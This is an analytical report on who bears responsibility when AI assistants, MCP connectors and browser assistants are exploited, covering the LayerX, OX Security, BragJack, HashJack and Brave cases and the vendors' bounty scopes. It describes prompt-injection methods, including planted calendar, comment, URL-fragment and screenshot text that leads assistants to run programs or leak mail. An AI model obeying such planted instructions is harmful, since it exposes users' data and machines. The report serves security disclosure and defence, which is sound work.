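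The two companies appear to disagree about consent. LayerX reports that no confirmation prompt appeared and concludes that Claude acted without the user's consent. Anthropic says the user had already agreed to do without prompts. Both accounts of what appeared on screen could be true, and LayerX does not list the permission settings it used. Repeating the test on a fresh installation with default settings would largely settle the matter. If Claude asked before running the program, the attack would depend on an earlier choice by the user, and if it didn't, Anthropic's reply would be much weaker.

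### Why Anthropic accepted one report and declined the other

| | Koi's report (2025) | LayerX's report (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the connectors | Anthropic | Another developer wrote the one that ran the program |
| Who installed them | The user | The user |
| Was a particular line of code wrong? | Yes | No |
| Who set the severity score | Anthropic confirmed 8.9 | LayerX assigned 10 |
| Anthropic's response | Full repair in 56 days | No repair |

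Users installed the connectors in both cases, so installation alone cannot explain the different answers, but they agreed to different things. Someone who adds a connector for opening web pages has not agreed to let it run programs, while someone who adds Desktop Commander has.

Whoever wrote a connector has to repair it, but whether it needs repair doesn't depend on who wrote it. If another developer had written the faulty Chrome connector, that developer would have had to fix it, and Anthropic would have had to decide whether to keep offering it in the meantime. Even if Anthropic had written both connectors in LayerX's test, each would still have worked as designed.

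Koi's report was probably easy to accept because it involved a faulty line of code, and everyone could agree on what correct code would do. But the presence of faulty code is a poor guide to which failures need preventing, because a user whose computer has been taken over by a stranger is no better off if every connector worked correctly.

Anthropic has a good case against blocking the combination outright. A programmer might ask Claude to read a bug report and run the test it describes, which also passes outside text to a connector that runs programs. Tasks like this are a large part of why programmers want such connectors. Asking for approval at every step would train people to approve without reading, which is the problem AWS warns about. Operating systems also let people install software that can delete their files, and few people would call that a flaw in the operating system.

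LayerX's best argument is that the user's consent was too general. People who let Claude run programs without asking are probably thinking only of their own requests. If they later add a calendar, that permission extends to anyone who can send them an invitation, and they aren't asked to approve the change. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in the same way.

LayerX argues that calendar data should not pass automatically to a program runner unless the user has given informed consent at least once. Anthropic could meet that request without blocking anything by having Claude Desktop ask before running a program once Claude has read text that outsiders can write. Users who need the combination could approve it permanently, as the programmer would, though most people with a calendar would refuse.

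Only Anthropic is well placed to add that question. The calendar connector's maker doesn't know what else the user has installed. Desktop Commander's maker could ask before each command but couldn't tell whether Claude had just read a stranger's invitation. It therefore seems fair to accept Anthropic's view that this was not a vulnerability in the usual sense and still hold the company responsible for the missing question, unless a test with default settings shows that Claude Desktop already asks it.

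Claude Desktop would need only two facts about each connector: whether outsiders can write what it reads, and whether it can do serious damage. Reviewing every combination instead would be impractical, since 50 connectors make 1,225 possible pairs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) already has a separate category for "Trust Boundary and Privilege Design Failures", which fits LayerX's case even though no code was wrong.

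Anthropic did repair a later flaw in Claude Desktop that let a malicious link submit an attacker's prompt without the user pressing "send". Rigsby reports in *Claude Flaws Reveal New Security Risks for AI Agents* that this flaw, combined with earlier ones, could have exposed private data. The repair is consistent with Anthropic's answer to LayerX, because a user who clicks a link has not agreed to send a prompt.

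Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that the case called for a shared-responsibility model for AI. CoSAI published one three months later. Anthropic both developed the AI model and built the application in this case, so CoSAI's integration-security row supports LayerX's position only if the reader treats Anthropic as the maker of Claude Desktop rather than as the model's developer.

### How MCP software starts local programs

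In April 2026 a larger dispute began over the code that starts connectors. When a connector runs on the user's own machine, the host has to start it as a program. The MCP project publishes software development kits, ready-made code that builders include in their products. A builder gives the kit a command naming the program to start, and the kit runs the command. The host and the connector then exchange text through a channel called stdio (standard input/output).

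The kit runs whatever command it receives. If the command does not start a working connector, the kit reports an error only after running it. This is harmless when the builder wrote the command but dangerous when the product lets someone else supply it, for example through a web settings page.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. OX sells software that detects the pattern, so it benefits when people worry about the flaw. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, thinks the report is worth reading but that its headline suggests more than the technical finding supports.

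OX found four kinds of attack. Strangers could enter commands in a product's settings or get past its filter. Planted text could make an AI code editor add a harmful connector, and an attacker could list a harmful connector in a marketplace. Only the attack on code editors needs a model's output, so most of OX's cases are ordinary software flaws, not interface failures. They are relevant here because they raise the same question of whether the supplier of a shared part must protect builders who use it carelessly.

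#### The estimates

The figure of 150 million downloads is a poor measure of how many people are at risk. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 73 million downloads for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, or about 152 million in total. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the MCP kit, so one installation can count more than once. Automated systems may also download a package again each time they rebuild a product. Many of these copies are presumably in products that never let an outsider choose a command.

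OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports "more than 200,000 public servers potentially exposed", which turns OX's upper limit into a minimum. OX's tests are firmer evidence, because its researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers.

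OX Security also lists ten CVE entries, all for products built on MCP rather than for MCP itself, so they show that these products needed repairs but not that the kits did. One CVE number appears twice, so only nine are distinct. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* credits OX's disclosures with more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but OX's table marks only three products as patched, six as reported and one as "warning".

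#### What Anthropic said

OX Security quotes Anthropic as calling the kits' behaviour "expected". In OX's paraphrase, Anthropic also considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for cleaning the input.

A sentence that flyingpenguin reprints from OX's full report supports part of this. In it, Anthropic calls the behaviour an explicit part of how these connectors work and adds, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic does not mention developers' duties there. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, made the clearest statement on those, calling the checking of untrusted input "the responsibility of the application author". Anthropic may well agree, but LangChain's and OX's words should not be cited as its position.

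Other companies gave similar answers. FastMCP said the behaviour was not a vulnerability, and the code editor Cursor called it intentional because users must accept any change to their list of connectors. The website flyingpenguin, which promotes a rival tool, treats five such replies as a sign of shallow thinking. They could equally mean that several engineering teams examined the design and found it normal, although saying so also saved each team work. Google, by contrast, called the behaviour in its Gemini command-line tool a "known issue" and said no fix was planned soon.

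SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's only apparent action was to change its guidance to recommend using these connectors "with caution".

#### The case for leaving the kits alone

A protocol cannot distinguish the commands its user wants from attacks, because the same command might be routine on a programmer's laptop and an attack on a company's server, and the kit receives identical text in both cases. Most programming languages have a similar function for starting programs. Their makers warn against passing it untrusted input, and when a product does so anyway, the usual response is to fix the product. On this view, Anthropic's "secure default" is defensible, because a builder who writes a fixed command and adds nothing else is safe from this attack.

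Filtering commands in MCP's kits might not work. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers knew about the risk, so they allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past the filter in one step because one of the permitted programs could run other commands. OX uses this to show that builders cannot protect themselves. But it also counts against one of OX's own proposals, a list of permitted commands in MCP's kits, because that list would probably have to include the general-purpose programs that many connectors need.

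#### The case for changing them

Thousands of builders use these kits, and some will get the protection wrong, as Flowise did. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that developers who rely on AI to write code are unlikely to question the underlying components if the AI does not flag a problem. A change in the official kits would protect every builder who installed the update, including those unaware of the problem.

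OX's two better proposals also avoid the objection that a protocol cannot determine what its user wants, because neither requires the kit to evaluate commands. One would have builders write complete commands in advance and let users choose only from those. The other would have the kit block arbitrary commands unless the builder turned on a setting whose name made the danger clear. Security teams could also search a product's code for that setting, which would help them find the danger even where the setting had not prevented it.

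The MCP project's point that it cannot enforce security through the protocol is weaker here, because the project publishes the kits and can choose their defaults.

It is less certain that the proposed setting would have prevented the failures OX found.

| Product | What OX found | Would a setting that was off by default have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letta, a platform for AI agents | The server accepted local programs, though its settings page offered only remote connections | Possibly, if Letta had left the setting off |
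| LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications | Anyone who could reach the settings page could enter a command without logging in | Probably not, because the page lets users add local connectors |
| Flowise | The product's filter failed | Probably not, because its developers already knew the risk |
| Windsurf, a code editor | Planted text added a connector, which started without approval | Probably not, because the editor has to start connectors that users add |

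LangFlow, Flowise and Windsurf were designed to run programs that their builders had not chosen, so their builders would probably have turned the setting on. A fixed list of complete commands would have been more effective, but it would have removed a feature their users wanted. These products needed logins, better isolation or a prompt showing what was about to run, and their builders were best placed to add them.

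#### Evidence that would decide it

Researchers could sample products that use the kits and count how many let an outsider influence the command, and how many of those need to. If most do it by accident, blocking it by default would prevent many failures with little disruption. If most do it on purpose, builders would turn the protection off and the change would achieve little.

The MCP project could also release a trial version that blocks arbitrary commands, then count how many builders turn the protection off without adding their own. If products started after the new guidance appeared have the flaw as often as older ones did, telling builders to be careful has not worked. Amazon's experience with changed defaults gives some reason to expect that result.

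On present evidence, the setting seems worth adding. Builders with a legitimate need would have to add one extra line, and the setting would probably protect some builders who had not thought about the risk. LangFlow would still be responsible for leaving its settings page open.

OX sent its request to Anthropic, but other parties may also have had to agree. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic presumably still had great influence over the kits, but anyone asking for a change now should also ask the maintainers of each kit.

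### What the MCP project now requires

The MCP project has assigned most of the new duties to host makers. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) proposed requiring any application with one-click installation to show the full command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. Delimarsky made the proposal in July 2025, well before OX's complaint. It is now final and does not change the core protocol.

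The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, which refers to the July 2026 version of the protocol, repeats this rule as a "MUST". It also recommends running local connectors in a sandbox with few privileges, but only as a "SHOULD". It describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", so the maintainers do not appear to have accepted OX's view of the design.

A consent screen helps when the person reading it is the person at risk. It would not have protected LangFlow, where the stranger entering the command would also have approved it. It could have helped Windsurf's users, because Windsurf changed its list of connectors without showing them what it was adding. OX Security found that Windsurf was the only code editor it tested where the attack needed no action from the user. Windsurf's makers were responsible for fixing the flaw whatever Anthropic decided about the kits, but Bustan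 told Assured (2026) that Windsurf had not answered OX's report and that the flaw remained unpatched.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that the kits' stdio channel "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a connector with reduced privileges is responsible for keeping it isolated. The maintainers reason that a malicious connector can already run any code once someone has started it. That is correct, but it does not address OX's complaint, which was about who gets to choose the program that is started. The project does accept reports of injection flaws in the kits themselves, so a fault like the one in Anthropic's Chrome connector would qualify if it appeared in a kit.

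### Connector marketplaces

A marketplace decides which connectors users can find and how easily they can install them. OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 marketplaces, and nine published it. According to bdtechtalks, GitHub rejected the entry and the code assistant Cline did not respond. flyingpenguin's statement that no marketplace caught the entry therefore overlooks GitHub's rejection. SecurityWeek takes that rejection as proof that marketplaces can run security checks on submissions, which makes it harder for the nine that published the entry to argue that they could not have checked it.

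Responsibility for these checks is divided even within the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project. The project says its security group leaves running and securing the registry to another group, and leaves instructions for securing a particular host to that product's documentation. This division is sensible, but an organisation that wants to know whether a connector is safe in Claude Desktop may have to ask the registry's maintainers, the connector's author and Anthropic.

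Assured reports that Bustan advises organisations to block unofficial marketplaces and use only GitHub's registry. This would keep out entries like OX's test entry, but an official source does not guarantee safe code, since the three faulty connectors that Koi found were at the top of Anthropic's own marketplace.

Anthropic could have found those faults by reviewing each connector's code before listing it. Reviewing connectors individually would not have caught the combination LayerX described, because the calendar connector and Desktop Commander each worked as described. OX proposes that marketplaces require a signed statement from each developer, and bdtechtalks suggests that the statement list the files and networks the connector will use. A host could use these statements to decide when to ask the user, but it would have to enforce them, since a malicious developer can sign a false one.

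## Failures involving browser extensions and browser assistants

A browser assistant is an AI model that can read web pages, and often act on them, from inside the user's browser. Anthropic's Chrome extension is one example. Like a desktop connector, it adds capabilities to the user's computer, but it works on pages that several other parties can also read or change. When something goes wrong, its maker can blame the website, the browser, another company's extension or the user who installed that extension.

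### Who shares a web page

A website's owner writes the page, and the browser's maker sets the rules for what pages and extensions can do. Other extensions, such as ad blockers, may change the page before the user sees it. The assistant's maker decides which pages the assistant can take instructions from and what it can do in response. The user chooses the extensions and signs in to the accounts that the assistant can then use.

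Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that browsers give an extension more authority than the pages it works on, but must not let it control another extension or the browser itself. An ad blocker can therefore rewrite a news site without gaining control of the browser.

Browser assistants complicate this ranking. Forever Security, a company that researches browser flaws, describes a typical assistant as a "body" inside the browser, which sees the screen and acts, and a "brain" on the maker's servers. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), the body accepts commands from one trusted web page run by the assistant's maker. But extensions can change web pages. If the body carries out any command from that page, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and an extension that alters the page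 can use the assistant's powers, including powers the user never gave the extension.

The same page can be harmless in one part of the browser and dangerous in another. In an ordinary tab, the web page for Google's Gemini assistant has no special powers, and Chrome deliberately lets extensions change it. In Chrome's built-in Gemini panel, the page could also read files, take screenshots and use the camera. Unit 42 treats interference with the page as expected behaviour in a tab and as a security flaw in the panel. This distinction is sensible because Google created the danger by giving the page new powers, even if nobody had changed the page or the extension.

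### BragJack

In September 2026 Forever Security published BragJack, a set of demonstrations in which one browser extension took over AI features in five products. Four are browsers built on the open-source software Chromium, namely Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon. The fifth is Anthropic's extension, Claude in Chrome.

| Product | What the extension could do | CVE | Severity score | Bounty |
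|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Read files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots, leak the browser profile | Yes | 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Edge | Control the assistant | Yes | 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Comet | Control the assistant, read files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile and history | No | None | $7,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the assistant | No | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the assistant | No | None | $600 |

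A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Nobody has reported real attacks of this kind, and each demonstration required the attacker's extension to be already running in the victim's browser. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome are based on Forever Security's own account.

The Chrome case only partly fits the definition of an interface failure, because an extension that has gained access to the camera doesn't need any output from the model. It still raises the question of who must secure the connection between two products that each work as intended.

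Google learned of the Chrome flaw on 23 October 2025 and fixed it in early January 2026. The flaw was in Chromium, so Microsoft passed the fix on to its users that month, as Windows Report's *New Microsoft Edge Update Addresses Major Security Issue* (2026) describes. Forever Security's Gal Weizman used the same idea to reach Edge's assistant, which Microsoft had to fix separately in July. Google could fix the shared code for everyone, but each company had to check the assistant it had added.

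### Why the outcomes differed

What the extension could do in each product explains part of the difference in payments. Google and Perplexity, whose products exposed the most, paid the most. But Forever Security lists only control of the assistant for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, and Microsoft still paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic. Control of one assistant may justify a higher payment than control of another, though nothing in the list suggests a gap that large.

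The severity scores are little help in comparing the products. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored the Chrome flaw, while Microsoft scored the one in Edge. In its advisory, Microsoft (2026) credits Weizman but describes something different from the BragJack demonstration. Microsoft says the flaw could expose file contents and that the user would have to tap twice, whereas Forever Security lists no access to files in Edge and no need for clicks. Microsoft also mentions neither an extension nor an assistant. It may have scored only the part of the finding that it considered a flaw, so its score of 4.2 is a poor measure of the damage a hijacked assistant could do.

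Microsoft also states that different "security authorities" manage the flawed component and the harmed component. In CVSS, a security authority is whatever enforces access, such as an operating system or an application. Two security authorities can belong to the same company, so Microsoft's statement does not imply that the components have different owners.

The lack of a CVE also doesn't mean that a flaw is mild. Forever Security considered Comet the worst case, but Comet has no CVE. Microsoft assigned the Edge CVE itself, which suggests that whether a flaw gets a CVE depends on the company's cataloguing habits as well as on the flaw.

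Different views of ownership could explain some of what remains, but the evidence is thin. All five companies paid, so none appears to have treated the problem as entirely someone else's. A small payment might mean that a company pays less for attacks that depend on a hostile extension, or that it pays little for all flaws. Comparing each payment with the same company's rewards for other ways of taking over its assistant would help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic usually pays several thousand dollars for such a flaw, the $600 would suggest that it paid less because the attack needed an extension, but if it usually pays about $600, the payment is not evidence about ownership.

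### Is a hostile extension the user's problem?

A company that receives such a report can answer that the user installed the extension and the browser allowed it. Unit 42 acknowledges that security researchers have often found extension attacks uninteresting for this reason. An assistant's maker also can't inspect every extension on a user's computer, and some extensions could do serious harm without any assistant.

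This defence works best when the extension gets only what the user gave it. *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (The Hacker News, December 2025) reported that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension that promised to protect the privacy of its six million Chrome users, was collecting everything they typed into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. OpenAI could not easily have stopped it, because a chat page must display the conversation to the user, and an extension with permission to read the page can read the conversation too.

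That clears the chatbot's maker, but it doesn't mean the user should have known better. Urban VPN Proxy had a rating of 4.7 and a "Featured" badge in Google's store. Koi found eight such extensions in Google's and Microsoft's stores, with more than eight million combined installations. Seven had badges, which TechSpot describes as endorsements suggesting that an extension had passed a quality or safety review. In June the security software vendor G DATA (2026) described similar collection by Smart Sidebar, an extension with more than 400,000 users and a rating of 4.6. A careful user would have checked these ratings and badges, so Google and Microsoft, which operate the stores, own part of the failure.

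An extension that was safe when the user installed it can also become harmful later. Unit 42 reports that criminals have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent harmful updates to existing users. An employer can reduce this risk by deciding which extensions its staff may install, but most home users lack the time and knowledge to choose extensions well.

The defence is much weaker for BragJack. Someone who installs an ad blocker has let it change web pages, but hasn't agreed to let it read files or operate an assistant signed in to their email. The assistant supplied those extra powers, and its maker chose which page could use them. Blaming the browser doesn't help most of these companies either, because Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Opera each make both the browser and the assistant.

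Anthropic is the exception, since it has to work within Google's rules for Chrome. But two earlier cases suggest that it still had important choices to make. Koi found that Claude's extension accepted instructions from any page on a domain ending in claude.ai. One of those domains ran code from Arkose Labs, an outside company that supplies tests to distinguish people from bots. Anthropic was therefore trusting a supplier's code, probably without meaning to. According to Koi's timeline, as given in VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, Anthropic repaired the extension in January 2026 and Arkose repaired its page in February. Either repair should have stopped this attack, but Anthropic's also protected users against faults on other pages that the extension had no need to trust.

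In the other case, LayerX reported that extensions could give Claude orders by exploiting the same kind of misplaced trust. Anthropic accepted responsibility for the flaw and told LayerX it would remove the faulty part. According to CSO's *Claude in Chrome is taking orders from the wrong extensions*, LayerX then found the part still in place, with extra approval steps for sensitive actions. Anthropic did not immediately respond to CSO. If LayerX is right, Anthropic still left users to do some of the work of containing the flaw. LayerX would prefer the assistant to accept messages only from extensions that Anthropic has named, which would spare users from judging each request.

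### HashJack

Cato Networks, which sells network security, tested another attack on assistants that needs no hostile extension. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a link to a genuine website, in a part of the address that the browser never sends to the site. If the user opened the link and asked the assistant a question, the assistant might follow the hidden instructions.

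This is fully an interface failure, because the model followed instructions in its input and the browser passed the whole address to the assistant, as its makers had designed it to do. Three companies received essentially the same report.

| Product | What the hidden text achieved | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Misleading advice, with links that Chrome often turned into searches | Intended behaviour; no repair when Cato published |
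| Copilot in Edge | Misleading advice, with links that opened only after a confirmation | Repair reported after 68 days |
| Comet | Misleading advice and links; private data sent out in the background | Final repair after 111 days |

Perplexity eventually rated the report critical because Comet had greater powers. Google's and Microsoft's assistants could do about the same amount of harm, so a difference in powers can't explain why those two companies disagreed. Microsoft fixed its product even though Edge already asked users to confirm before following a link.

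Google's reasons are known mainly through Simonovich, who told Help Net Security (*New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*) that Google does not treat control of a model's output, or even harmful instructions in it, as a security vulnerability. Google regarded the effect as "social engineering", meaning it tricks a person without breaking through a technical barrier. Google accepted only one bug, a low-severity one in which Chrome sometimes failed to turn a generated link into a search.

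Google's position has some merit. Assistants can repeat false claims from any web page, and a security team that treated each case as a vulnerability would have little time for other work. Simonovich also thinks widespread attacks are unlikely, because the victim has to open the link and then consult the assistant.

A bank can't remove HashJack's text as it could a false statement on its own site, because the text sits after the "#" in the page's address and never reaches the bank's servers. The bank's customer sees the real page with advice beside it that seems to be about that page. The browser's maker could stop this particular attack by withholding the part of the address after the "#" from the assistant. Claude in Chrome resisted Cato's tests because it had no direct access to that part.

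If Chrome withheld the URL fragment, the assistant might sometimes lose useful context, since websites use the fragment to mark a place on a page. That small loss seems reasonable for an assistant that gives advice beside banking and medical pages. Google can make the change without revising its definition of a vulnerability, because the definition determines which team handles a report, while the tracing method is used to find the component best able to prevent the harm, which here is Chrome.

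### Perplexity's changing answers

Perplexity's final fix for HashJack came after Cato's report was initially rejected. Cato first wrote to Perplexity on 30 July 2025 and, after failing to reach the company, opened a case with Bugcrowd, which screened reports for Perplexity as it did for OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed the case as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify a security impact. It reopened the case after Cato supplied more examples, but nothing further happened until October, when Perplexity admitted that the report had been mishandled.

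A flaw that LayerX named CometJacking had a similar history. LayerX reported in 2025 that a single malicious link could make Perplexity's Comet browser collect emails, calendar entries and other data the user had let it access, and send them to an attacker. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact. It later told TIME that LayerX had worded the report badly and ignored requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had found and patched the problem independently. It added that nobody had exploited the flaw.

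Both companies may be describing the exchange fairly, and their messages would show how clear the report was. There is little room to dispute that Perplexity owns the failure. The link worked through a browser and an assistant that Perplexity had built, and the company's patch is hard to reconcile with its first answer that there was no security impact. People routinely open links without expecting one to empty their mailbox, so the user's click doesn't change who owns the failure.

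Perplexity rejected a later report from SquareX, another browser-security company, and did not reverse itself. In November 2025 SquareX warned that Comet contained a feature able to run commands on the user's computer, and that an attacker who reached it could take over the machine. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, a Perplexity spokesperson said that users set up such local connectors themselves, choose the command and confirm any further commands. Perplexity also told SecurityWeek that the only possible risks were people "being phished and convinced to manually load malware", or a Perplexity employee replacing the browser's own extension with a malicious one.

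SquareX replied that other researchers had reproduced its result. It wanted Perplexity to document the feature clearly and let users turn it off. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* summarises the worry as dependence on Perplexity's servers, employees and internal security. According to TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser*, SquareX also noticed an unannounced change to Comet after it published its report. The timing suggests a link, but browsers update often, and the change alone doesn't prove that Perplexity accepted the complaint.

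Perplexity's two explanations imply different owners for the failure. If an attacker must persuade the user to load malware by hand, the user can fairly bear much of the responsibility, as with any downloaded program. If the attack needs a dishonest Perplexity employee or a compromised Perplexity website, the user can do nothing about it. Perplexity's consent screens would be relevant only if they still appeared when the request came from Perplexity's own compromised software. Anyone who updates a browser accepts some risk of this kind, so the feature isn't necessarily a flaw. But an off switch would let people who never use local connectors avoid the added risk.

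### Brave's reports and the limits of repair

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, reported a more basic problem in Comet to Perplexity in July 2025 and published it the following month. If a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion, text planted in a comment could lead it to open the user's email and retrieve a login code. Perplexity tried to fix this, but according to Willison, Brave later reported that the fixes had failed. He also points out that Brave was building a rival assistant, Leo, and so faced the same problem.

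Brave went on to find related flaws in other products. Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes how Comet could follow text in a screenshot that was too faint for a person to notice. They reported this flaw on 1 October 2025 and published it 20 days later. The article also describes a flaw in the Fellou browser, which sent a page's contents to its model when the user had only asked to visit the page. Brave had told Fellou about it two months earlier, and Brave's published timeline lists no repair by either company. Brave's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* explains that Brave held back the details of a similar flaw in that browser after Opera asked for time to fix it.

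These attacks get around one of the web's oldest protections, the browser rule that normally stops one website from reading another's data. The rule prevents a comment on Reddit from opening a reader's mailbox, but an assistant can bypass it because it acts with the user's own logins. Neither Reddit nor the email provider has done anything unusual, and to the email provider the activity looks like a customer reading messages. The assistant's maker connected the two sites, which is a strong reason to give it the main responsibility for preventing these attacks.

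Perplexity had accepted some of that duty before Comet's launch by hiring the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the assistant. In one test, the firm got Comet to collect the contents of a Gmail account and send them out. In Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the audit with helping to close such gaps before release. Brave's first report shows how much an audit can miss, even when the builder commissions it early and acts on the results.

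Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that researchers tested seven AI browsers and tricked the agents in four of them into giving up personal data. The other three might fail against different attacks, but because they withstood these, it is harder for a company to argue that its own browser's failure was unavoidable.

*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes flaws that a vendor can patch from the authority an assistant has while it works, "which no patch touches". If an employee lets an assistant use an email account, planted text could still cause it to send email even after a perfect fix for BragJack.

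Chaikin and Sahib propose that browsers keep an assistant's browsing separate from the user's ordinary browsing, and let the assistant open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks. With that separation, the assistant could not have opened the mailbox in response to the Reddit comment unless the user had signed in to the mailbox in the assistant's browsing. The separation would not have helped with BragJack in Chrome, where the extension reached files and a camera that need no login.

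Only the browser's maker can build the separation, and it should probably be the default, since people who want a summary of a web page rarely need the assistant to have access to their email. The deploying organisation can then decide which accounts its staff may add. If it gives an assistant access to the payroll system for convenience, it is responsible for that decision, but it can decide sensibly only if the maker has told it what the assistant can do there without asking.

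## Reporting a failure that no single company owns

Someone who finds an interface failure usually has to report it before the companies involved have agreed which of them owns it. The choice of recipient matters because a report can stall with people who cannot fix the failure, as happened with the reports about Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's log viewer. The finder also has to decide how many companies to tell, how much to show each of them and when to go public.

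### Starting with the application builder

It makes sense to report the failure first to whoever can stop the harm soonest by changing something they control. When data leaks through an image or a link, that is usually the application builder. People may prefer to report to the model developer, which is better known and often pays bounties, but it will probably reply that the software displaying the output is not its product.

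Many builders are poorly prepared to receive reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors chosen from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. They found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of them (36%). About 40% of the vendors paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address. Just 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model developers did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel.

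A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. The code editor Cursor had such a policy but has still patched flaws involving planted instructions. The figures also stop in August 2025, before several large companies expanded their programmes. But Gartner's lists favour established products, and smaller builders are probably less prepared.

Piao and colleagues recommend that application builders either forward relevant reports to the model developer or name the AI services they use and direct reporters to the right policies. Forwarding seems better for interface failures, because an outsider often can't tell which model produced an answer. But naming the services takes little effort and helps even when the builder is slow to reply.

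If the builder has no reporting channel, the deploying organisation is a good second choice. It is a paying customer, so the builder is more likely to respond to it, and it may be able to switch the feature off in the meantime.

### What four large companies pay for

A bug bounty's scope defines which products and kinds of flaw qualify for a reward. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have set different scopes.

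OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March, alongside an existing programme for conventional security flaws. The new programme covers attacks in which an outsider uses text to hijack an OpenAI agent and make it leak private information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other "depending on scope and ownership". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the new programme also accepts flaws in connectors and MCP integrations, and pays up to $7,500.

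Google opened a separate bug bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists unauthorised actions and leaks of sensitive data among the flaws that qualify. SecurityWeek puts the top reward for a data leak at $15,000. But Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safety rules) and alignment issues, because it does not think a bounty is the right way to handle problems with content.

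Google most likely pays for the harmful result and not for the injection alone, since planted instructions usually cause the leaks it pays for. A reporter should therefore begin with the data that left the product and then explain the planted text. The survey of vendors supports this advice beyond Google. When policies described AI flaws by the security goal they violated, such as control over who can read data, 91% of the mentions were in scope, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking. The last two figures rest on only 14 and 11 mentions.

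The survey is less helpful on renderers because it combines harmful and insecure output in one category, with 10 mentions in scope and 12 out of scope. Insecure output is close to what OWASP calls improper output handling, while harmful output mostly concerns offensive or misleading text. Companies may well accept reports of insecure output and refuse reports of harmful output, but the combined figure would not show this difference.

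Microsoft went furthest towards ignoring who owns the flawed code. In *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), it extended its bounties to any critical flaw with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on its online services, even if another company or open-source volunteers wrote the code. It observed that flaws often emerge "at the seams where components interact" and promised to do whatever was needed to fix them. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that the change led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in rewards. The wider scope seems to have been affordable, since Microsoft paid at least $20 million in bounties over the year.

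Anthropic's May 2026 rules cover its infrastructure and code. They exclude "issues related to model content and responses", for which Anthropic provides a separate email address. The rules list jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples but do not mention planted instructions, so a reporter can't be sure where to report those. Anthropic may pay $100 if it coordinates a repair that another company makes.

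#### One leak under four sets of rules

Suppose a software company builds an assistant for accountants on a model it rents from another company. Text planted in an invoice makes the model write an image address containing a client's tax number, and the assistant's chat window loads the image. No company has published a decision on this exact case, so the last column is an interpretation of the rules.

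| Model developer | Closest rule | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pays when outside text hijacks an OpenAI agent | Not covered, unless an OpenAI page or connector took part in the leak |
| Google | Pays for data leaks in Google's own products | Not covered, and the reporter needs the builder's permission to test |
| Microsoft | Pays for critical flaws that affect its online services, whoever wrote the code | Not covered if the flaw affects only the builder's service |
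| Anthropic | Pays for flaws in its own infrastructure and code | Not covered, though the reporter could email Anthropic about the model's behaviour |

All four would probably send the reporter back to the builder. This is reasonable for the repair, because the builder controls the chat window. But the builder may have no reporting channel, and the model developer may never learn that its model followed the planted text. Other builders using the same model could have the same problem.

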